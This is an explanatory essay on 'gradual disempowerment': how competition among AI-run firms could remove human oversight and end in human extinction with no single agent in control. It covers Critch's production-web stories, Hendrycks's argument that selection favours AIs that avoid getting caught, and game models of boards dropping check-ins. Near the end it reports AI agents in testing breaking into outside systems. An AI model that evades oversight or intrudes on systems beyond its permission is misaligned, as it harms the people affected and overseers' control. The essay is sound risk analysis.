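# How AI-run firms could disempower humanity with no single agent in control

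## The question and the concepts it needs

Some AI safety researchers argue that people could lose control of their future to AI systems even if no system, company or person tries to take it. They call this disempowerment, the lasting loss of humans' ability to influence what happens to them and to the world. In one version of the argument, companies hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, the automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and by the time people want to stop them, nobody can. Each company still does roughly what companies do today, and closing any one of them would change little because competitors would pick up its business.

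The claim is puzzling because when one group loses control, another usually gains it. When an army occupies a country, it gains the power that the inhabitants lose, and the inhabitants know whom to resist. In the scenario with AI-run firms, it is hard to name anyone who holds the power humanity has lost. This raises the questions of whether the scenario makes sense and, if it does, why billions of people would let it happen.

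The better-known account of an AI catastrophe does not raise this difficulty. In that account, a single AI system becomes far more capable than everything around it, perhaps by repeatedly improving its own design, perhaps while deceiving the people who built it, and then seizes power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this account in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such a system would need a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, lays out the book's core argument as a series of propositions. The first is that a system that is sufficiently intelligent relative to the others will have this advantage and will determine the fate of the world. The second is that a system whose intelligence grows at a rapidly accelerating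 rate is likely to gain the advantage.

Much of the safety work assumes a culprit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that discussions of AI risk mostly concern either people who misuse AI on purpose or AI systems that strike suddenly to gain a decisive strategic advantage. So researchers have worked on keeping AI systems honest and testing them for dangerous capabilities. If people can lose control without a culprit, all of that work could achieve its aims and still not prevent the loss.

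*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by the University of California, Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), illustrates this possibility with a fictional story. Scientists publish a free algorithm that answers questions about a person from public or purchasable data. Employers ask it whether applicants are likely to be arrested in the next year and reject those it flags. Some of those people, left without work, steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and it directs them to the unemployed. News of the arrests spreads on social media, and the algorithm uses it to rate the same people as even more likely to be arrested. Courts and regulators try to ban the tool but struggle to build a case against the use of public information.

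Nobody in this story intends to create an underclass, and firing one employer's hiring manager would not undo it. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could become disempowered in a similar way. This is a much larger claim, because the people the algorithm shuts out are a minority, and the rest of society still employs, polices and votes, so it could in principle change the law. For everyone to be disempowered, society would have to lose that ability to intervene.

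An industry can resist control without a single mind directing it. Critch and Russell give the example of the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with their regulators. The comparison with AI-run firms is limited, because people still own, staff and buy from oil companies.

### Agents, principals and alignment

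In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for the sake of some result. A driver who takes a side street to avoid a traffic jam is an agent, but the jam is not, because it has no goal. The jam can still outlast every car that was in it when it formed, as new cars join at the back and others leave at the front. Many AI systems now count as agents in a practical sense, because they carry out a series of steps towards a goal that a user gives them. Philosophers disagree about whether a company is an agent over and above the people in it.

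A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. Somebody who sells a house through an estate agent is that agent's principal. If an AI system runs a company's daily business, its principal might be the company's board.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. It can be intent-aligned and still make mistakes, like an accountant who sincerely tries to lower a client's tax bill but gets the arithmetic wrong. An accountant who steers the client towards products that pay him a commission is not aligned in this sense, even if his arithmetic is correct. The definition covers only what the principal wants, so a lawyer who serves a landlord faithfully also fits it, even if the tenant loses her flat as a result. In a world full of intent-aligned AI systems, many principals would get what they ask for, but that doesn't determine how the rest of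 humanity would fare.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" more widely, for the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to whole economies and states as well as to software. In their example, a shopper in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas, most of them working for their own pay, keep up a long chain of production. The chain is fairly well aligned with the shopper in this wider sense even if nobody in it cares about her. Each AI system could do its principal's bidding while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want, and much of the debate is about whether this would happen.

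### One power or several

A world is unipolar if one actor dominates it, and multipolar if several powerful actors exist and none dominates. In discussions of AI, the actors may be states, companies or AI systems. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which follows Bostrom's division of possible futures, describes the multipolar case as one in which AI systems stop improving before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, for instance because governments have signed a treaty. A multipolar world could still become unipolar later.

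A singleton is a stronger notion than unipolarity. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Competition can continue under a singleton, much as shops compete in a shopping centre whose landlord sets the opening hours, allots the units and can evict any tenant. Bostrom's possible forms include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent computer. He uses "agency" so broadly that if all advanced cultures came to share the same fundamental values, those values together with the people who hold them would qualify.

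According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. These are collective action problems, in which each member of a group does better by acting one way, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone acted another way. For example, when spectators at a football match stand up to see over the row in front, soon everyone is standing and nobody sees better than before, but the first person to sit down sees nothing. A steward could make everyone sit, but a multipolar world may have no authority that can do the same. Bostrom does not conclude that a singleton is desirable, because if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

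Disempowerment with no single agent in control could also happen slowly or quickly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories of both kinds, in which humanity dies out through AI and no single source of human or automated agency is the cause. In the slow ones, software replaces managers, engineers and banks over years. In the fastest, self-copying factories are spreading across the Earth's surface little more than a year after a company releases the bargaining software that starts the process.

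An existential catastrophe is any permanent destruction of what humanity could have become, including human extinction. Suppose a court places a healthy adult under guardianship for life. She has food, a room and medical care, but she will never again decide where she lives or how she spends her money. Most people would say that something terrible has happened to her, although she is alive and comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues reason similarly about humanity. They call humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they treat permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They think it could plausibly end in extinction, but they would also see an enormous loss in an economy that kept living standards at today's level if people could no longer direct it towards their own ends.

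That judgment is a claim about value, so a reader who cares mainly about comfort could accept every prediction in the argument and still reject the judgment. The same reader could not dismiss the outcome in Critch's stories this way, because people in them run out of farmland, drinking water and finally breathable air.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern line of thought starts outside academic research, with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, described "multipolar traps", competitions in which those who sacrifice some other value for an advantage prosper, and the rest must do the same or drop out. Moloch, a name he took from an Allen Ginsberg poem, was his answer to who keeps a system going when everybody hates it. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, described robot firms with robot workers and robot owners, trading among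 themselves until economic activity has lost its connection with human purposes. He doubted this would happen, because he expected some laboratory to produce a superintelligent AI before anyone could build an economy around such firms. Critch and David Krueger then brought the worry into a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), or ARCHES, which treats unemployment through automation as a possible slippery slope to extinction through automation.

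In a March 2021 post, Critch named the general pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example was a "production web" of self-sufficient automated companies. In 2023, Critch and Russell published a taxonomy that sorts AI risks by who is accountable for the harm. Its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers cases in which no one is uniquely accountable for creating or using the technology. In January 2025, Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state, arguing that all three serve people largely because they need people to function. They also dropped the requirement of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, hence the name gradual disempowerment.

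By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates it with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known his workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner replaces his whole staff. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do", and that gradual disempowerment is his top concern.

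## Processes that continue whichever agents take part

The hammer manufacturer in CBS News's hypothetical example could sell his factory rather than dismiss his workers. The buyer would face the same competitor and the same price-conscious customers, and would probably install the robots. The competition is therefore a better guide than the owner's character to whether robots will end up making the hammers. Critch's concept of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is meant for cases like this. Such a process does not depend on who carries out its steps, and it is robust, meaning that it returns to its course after a disturbance.

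*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduces both properties with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep walking and he hurries to catch up. It is also what Critch calls "agent-agnostic". The walkers change places along the way, and whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route while the others mostly follow, but the group arrives even if a different person leads at every corner. Unlike the people in Critch's AI stories, the walkers want to get where they are going.

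Someone who wants to keep one of the walkers, Maria, away from the restaurant could persuade only her, but then she has to leave her friends and miss the meal. If he persuades the group to eat somewhere else, she goes with them. Critch points out that persuading the group is sometimes easier, especially where its agreement is fragile. He thinks something similar may hold for AI, so that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not avert a catastrophe, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The restaurant example supports this only for loose agreements, because nobody in the group loses much from a change of plan. Companies that profit from an industry as it is would resist changing it.

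Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that the term applies where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. He would ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, or whether companies are likely to capture their regulator, before looking at any one firm.

For the same reason, Critch treats avoiding harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a result the designer wants. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her. The auctioneer doesn't need to know anything about the bidders' characters.

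### The production web, in four versions

Critch's main example is a fictional history. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with human language processing. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants" that read a company's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct staff and settle some conflicts, so they let it. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing the chief executive, and companies that hold back from using it start to fall behind their competitors.

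The automated companies then begin to trade with each other, because they negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can make everything they need. One develops an engineering assistant that improves the management software, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

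Oversight weakens at the same time. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't find much harm either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too widespread, well defended and necessary for anyone to stop the companies. The companies no longer need to please people, and they exhaust the resources that humans need but machines don't.

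Critch says that each company's objective is roughly to maximise production, but that its true objective lies in a large, opaque network of parameters that its developers tuned to yield productive business practices. Some readers replied that this simply assumes misaligned AI.

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. The first product is a coding assistant, so engineers automate their own jobs before managers automate theirs, and companies replace chief technology officers before chief executives. Some companies use the assistant to write negotiation software, which speeds up their deals. Later, a company inside the web builds a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next. The same small economy forms, governments fail in the same way, and people die out.

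In version 1c the banks and governments cope better. Some banks automate themselves and handle the companies' money, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their exports and output boom, so the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. This competition defeats the reporting requirements, which a reader of 1a might have expected to save humanity. Some people ask officials to shut the web down, but the officials see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

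In all three versions automation increases, human control decreases and humanity dies out. For the web to escape control, Critch writes, it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, only that they eventually do. A weakness of the exercise is that he changes who does what and when, but never lets the overseers keep up. For example, no version has the largest economies keep strict rules and refuse imports from countries that don't. The stories therefore can't show that the outcome is robust in the real world. Critch makes a more modest claim for them, suggesting that readers who find them easy to imagine probably already find the background market forces realistic.

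Critch and Russell's retelling makes the middle of the story more pleasant and its end less certain. Average quality of life improves in almost every country. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, can't match their competitors' prices and fall behind. At the end, people must decide when and how to shut the web down by force. In the best case they manage it, then live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Critch and Russell also distinguish two forms of competitive pressure. A company gains speed by automating its own work, and it gains more by dealing with other automated companies, since a fast company that waits for a slow supplier loses much of its advantage. This preference for fast partners leads automated companies to supply and buy from each other, and once they do, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

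Critch and Russell use algal blooms to show that production without people is possible. The blooms take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and they sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers. Algae never depended on people, though, whereas an AI industry would at first depend on them completely. To illustrate how such dependence could end, they use colonies, many of which relied on a home nation until they were strong enough to revolt. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. These comparisons show that dependence can end or change direction, but not how likely that is between people and AI-run firms.

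Version 1d runs much faster. A company releases automated bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and earn money without conventional management. There are dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They run anonymous news sites that release true information selectively, and they give away houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage owners from supporting regulation. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The speed is fictional, and Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen in reality. The three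 DAOs avoid a conflict by dividing the planet into sectors, while the humans fail to agree in time, so the story doesn't require AI systems to be bad at making agreements with each other.

### Flash wars

Critch applies the same method to war. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, each country sets its system to answer any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, each country has people watch the system's outputs and publicly orders them to retaliate if they see an attack. One system malfunctions and misinforms the people watching it, and war follows with the same result.

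Policymakers often want a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a machine proposes. This helps little if the person has only the machine's report to go on and a standing order to obey, as in the second version. Still, a person can disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. According to Critch, both versions share the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. War is possible in both, but it is probably less likely in the second, so the change of agent matters.

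Critch thinks extinction might be less likely in a slow war, because somebody has more time to propose peace, but he doesn't rule extinction out. Each side could reluctantly keep building more autonomous weapons, aimed at the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### The control loop and two explanations

A control loop is feedback that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. For example, when an open window cools a room, a thermostat turns up the heating and the temperature recovers. Critch argues that if an agent-agnostic process is robust, some loop of this kind is probably sustaining it.

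In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. Suppose one company decides to keep its human managers. Its deals take longer and its prices are higher, so some customers leave. It can then automate after all, or shrink as automated rivals take over its customers. Either way, automated companies end up with a larger share of production. Banks face the same choice, and software ends up managing the money whether automated rivals replace them (as could happen in 1a) or they automate themselves (as in 1c). An observer who knows the loop can predict this general direction without knowing which companies will automate and which will be replaced.

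Nobody sets the target for competition the way an owner sets a thermostat. It results from what customers, investors and rival companies each do for their own reasons. The loop works only if customers can switch companies. A law requiring every hammer maker to keep a human manager would remove the penalty for keeping one, at least until imports arrived from a country without the law. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent, although it would count as one under an informal definition he offers.

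Critch also gives two explanations of the catastrophe, both of which he considers true. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity, and each played a significant part but none was primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually removed humans from control and then drove them extinct. He compares the two explanations with chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body in different terms.

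The explanations suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. This is demanding because an exception could gain customers from the companies that hold back. The second suggests lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch concedes that more work is needed on what level is tolerable and on what would convince the companies that a new arrangement is more cooperative. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

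### A substitution test

Critch does not offer a procedure for deciding whether a given process is agent-agnostic. The AI governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already come close to one in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), where they wrote that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". An analyst could turn this into a test by picking an outcome and one participant, imagining that the participant disappears or behaves differently and that others have time to fill its role, and asking whether the probability of the outcome has changed. If the probability falls only from 30% to 29%, the process doesn't depend on that participant, but if it falls to 5%, it does.

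With groups of AI agents, experimenters can actually remove participants. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests a system whose agents have assigned roles in shared tasks such as web development. The researchers terminated 20%, 40% and then 60% of the agents. The system kept performing well at every level, while the accuracy of the comparison systems fell sharply. When the researchers planted a malicious agent that tried to mislead the others, MA-Mesh's average accuracy was 45 percentage points higher than one competitor's.

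Within the range that the researchers tried, the process continued when agents failed because they had built in a way to recover. The agents check each other's output against their assigned roles, and the system restores a failed agent's function according to its role. The comparison systems also had more than one agent, so having several agents was not enough to make them robust. This fits Critch's idea that a control loop keeps such a process going. It is little evidence that an economy has such a loop, since the designers built this process to survive.

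The fatal crash of one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018 did not come from a process that would continue whichever agents took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. If those engineers had left the brake on, the crash very probably would not have happened, and nobody else was about to cause it.

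The result changes if the outcome is described more broadly, for example as some company putting an unsafe car on the road to keep up with its rivals. One careful team at Uber would make much less difference to that outcome, because other teams would feel similar pressure. The same event can fail the test as a particular crash but come closer to passing it as an example of a general tendency, so anyone who applies the test has to say which they mean.

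The test doesn't define how small a change in probability counts as no change. One company among a hundred might alter the probability by a third of a percentage point, which looks negligible, but all hundred together might alter it by thirty points. The test also doesn't specify how many participants to replace at once. Every process stops if all its participants leave, so a claim of robustness is informative only if it includes a number, like the 60% in the experiment.

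Whether a process continues when its agents change also depends on what replaces them. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that analyses public data. When the researchers removed the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system produced no meaningful output in 243 to 280 cases, because the other agents couldn't compensate. Removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report only lowered the quality. But the researchers removed the role along with the agent. A different language model could presumably have filled the same role, and the system would then have seemed not to depend on which model it used. Similarly, a market passes this test more easily if one profit-seeking company replaces another than if a customer-owned cooperative does.

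Timescale is the remaining difficulty. Closing the leading maker of some essential machine might delay a production web by five years without preventing it. If governments used those years to agree on common rules, the delay would change the outcome. Something faster can also cause extinction before a robust process does. Critch later called the danger "extinction by industrial dehumanization". A reader who commented on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* doubted that it would cause extinction in the next decade, because the technology it needs would also allow someone to kill everyone sooner, deliberately or by accident.

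### Accidents, structural risks and inadequate equilibria

Critch treats "accident" and "agent-agnostic process" as labels that can both fit a flash war. The war begins with a malfunction, and he agrees that more reliable detection systems would make one less likely, but the malfunction kills everyone only because both countries have promised annihilation. People also use "accident" to mean different things. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, the Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah said that when the risk comes from deploying a product, the word suggests to him that somebody is to blame, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

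One reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers had probably realised that switching off the brake made the car less safe. The reader preferred the legal scale of intent, recklessness, negligence and accident. That scale describes what one person knew and wanted, whereas the substitution test is about what would have happened with somebody else in that person's place. A reckless engineer can therefore be either replaceable or decisive.

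Structural risk is much closer to Critch's idea. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that discussions of misuse and accidents look only at the last step before a harm, and wanted analysts to examine how technology changes people's situations and incentives. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, this helped cause a war that many participants saw as defensive. Their AI example concerns nuclear weapons. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

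Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls this essentially the same idea as Critch's. It adds that structural risk is mainly a way of looking at risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural. Critch sees one difference: Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to control loops. In the avalanche example, many different skiers could set off the same slope, but if one stays at home, nothing sends another in his place. When a company leaves a profitable market, however, a competitor has a reason to go after its customers.

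In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky traces society's failures to three kinds of cause. Sometimes the people who decide are not the people who benefit, and sometimes one side knows things that the other can't check. The cause he stresses most is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour even though a different equilibrium would be better. For example, if all of a person's friends use a messaging service that they all dislike, she gains nothing by being the only one to leave.

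This explains why a bad state persists, while Critch's stories are about change. In the production web, people start from a situation that many of them like, and the companies keep changing what they do. Still, *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of Yudkowsky's book, describes a mistake that also appears in Critch and Russell's story. People fail because they suppose that they can win just by doing better on whatever they personally care about. The companies that keep human workers do well on what they value, but their customers are choosing by price.

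Critch says explicitly that some agent-agnostic processes are good. He thinks the process in which AI companies cut safety standards to keep up with each other is harmful, but he cites historical work showing that competition has sometimes pushed standards up or towards the middle, depending on the industry. He endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to supply regulatory solutions, which he sees as an attempt to start a process that would protect society. He also wants AI developers to learn from what social scientists call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Aircraft carriers are a standard example. Their crews change constantly, so the routines for landing planes safely have to work with whoever is on deck.

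## How competition removes people from decisions

In Critch's stories, competitive pressure keeps the production web on course. When readers questioned those stories, Critch described how this pressure affects a single company whose board has made an AI system its chief executive. At first the directors meet with the system regularly and give it their views, so it follows their wishes more closely than it otherwise would. Over time they find that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the system to act without them more and more often. It may warn them that they will like fewer of its decisions, but they want speed. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

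Even a short meeting can cause a long delay if the company has to wait for it. Suppose a company's AI system can negotiate a supply contract in an hour, but the board approves contracts only on Mondays. If a supplier makes a good offer on a Tuesday, the company can't accept it for six days, and a rival whose system needs no approval will have signed the contract that Tuesday afternoon.

The system obeys its board throughout, and the directors lose control by giving an order they would rather not give. A simple game shows why sensible directors might do this. Two competing firms each decide whether to keep their check-ins. The payoffs are illustrative and count both a firm's profits and how closely it follows its directors' wishes.

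| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps check-ins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A drops them** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops them, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A therefore does better to drop them whatever B does, and B's directors can reason the same way. Both firms drop their check-ins and get 2, when both could have had 3. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that brings its check-ins back falls from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a bargaining failure, since both firms would gain from a binding agreement to keep their check-ins.

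The result depends on the numbers. If check-ins prevented enough expensive mistakes, a firm that was the only one to drop them might get 2.5 instead of 4, and it would do better to keep them as long as its rival did. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and giving its author's own views, states a similar condition, that owners and managers have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel" if human involvement only slows the business down. Directors have a selfish reason to keep meeting with an AI executive that still makes blunders, but that reason weakens as the executive improves.

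Firms make this choice repeatedly. Suppose both boards would answer a rival's move by dropping their own check-ins for good. A firm that moves first then gets 4 in one quarter and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 each time. Moving first is worthwhile only if its directors value the next quarter's payoff at less than half of this quarter's. But the threat works only if each firm can see whether the other's board still meets, and boards meet in private. With hundreds of firms, it is also harder to punish the one that moved first. The boards could try to sign an agreement, though Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle. A government could also impose a charge of more than 1 on dropping check-ins, which would make keeping them the better choice.

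### A race in which safety costs speed

Boards can cut check-ins gradually, from weekly to monthly and then to once a year. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each of *n* teams also decides how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *µ* is small.

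Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. With *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, *ε*, in the cases where it would have won anyway. All *n* teams are equally likely to win, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

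*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise they choose total safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams *s* falls to 1/5, and four races in five do. If the two teams' enmity is only 0.5, they take no risks at all.

Teams behave differently if they know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the best team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 1.5:

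| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them (*e*) and on how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety (*µ*).

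Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk when skill matters little but can lower it when skill matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, for example, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. The figure falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

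In the model, the race ends when somebody builds the first AI, whereas real companies sell one system after another, and the second-best system earns money too. That should lower *e*, because losing one round hurts a company less, but it also gives companies many more chances to cut precautions. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, yet a company whose customers pay extra for reliable software might gain by taking more precautions.

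### Selection without a decision

In both models, somebody works out what is profitable. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could remove people from decisions even if nobody did. Firms whose boards dropped their check-ins out of laziness would prosper, firms whose boards kept them out of conviction would lose business, and new firms would copy the ones that prospered. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they will differ from each other because users will want different systems, later ones will resemble earlier ones because developers will build new versions from old ones, and some kinds will spread faster because more customers will adopt them.

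In a fictional story by Hendrycks, people at first inspect the AI's work carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, companies remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". Critch's directors stop meeting because the meetings cost them business, whereas these overseers stop checking because it seems pointless. A long run without errors is some evidence that a system is reliable, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. Companies in the story go on to give the same systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

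Competition would also select among the AI systems themselves. A system with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes earn more. A system that a company has built into its daily operations is also likely to stay in use longer than one it could easily switch off. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, even if they don't intend it.

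The three conditions are easy to meet, but they establish only that some traits will spread. Hendrycks's own example of selection outside biology is web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, Google's Chrome took over, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. This left users better off. Hendrycks's conclusion about AI also requires that harmful traits give a competitive advantage, which they do only if customers and courts fail to notice them. He argues that such failures will become more likely as AI systems come to know more than the people judging them, because people will then reward whatever looks right to them.

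Selection must also be stronger than deliberate design. It would have little to act on if one careful laboratory supplied everyone with a safe system so cheaply that nobody built another, but Hendrycks considers this highly improbable. Competition must continue too, and he accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop it.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. People could read the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas modern systems learn from data in ways that even their developers don't fully understand. Developers accepted this because the new systems performed better. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and developers mostly gave up oversight for abilities that no transparent system could have provided. This history therefore doesn't settle whether they would give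 up oversight for a small advantage over a rival.

### The frontier AI companies in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced models are a better test, because their staff talk openly about the danger and about each other. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote the policy that governs when it holds a model back. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader behaves similarly when everyone's capability is known, taking more precautions the further ahead it is. This is the year's clearest sign that competition constrains these companies, since Anthropic had made the promise itself and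 withdrew it on grounds of competition. However, the change affected what the company promised to do in the future and did not end a pause already under way.

Both companies did pause some work a few months later. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

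If the pressure were always as strong as in the two-firm game, neither company would have paused. But a company whose software has just attacked a stranger has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits and worried customers. The two companies also paused at roughly the same time, so neither had long to get ahead of the other. The pauses therefore show that competition allows a few weeks' caution after an accident, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year as a precaution while its rivals continued.

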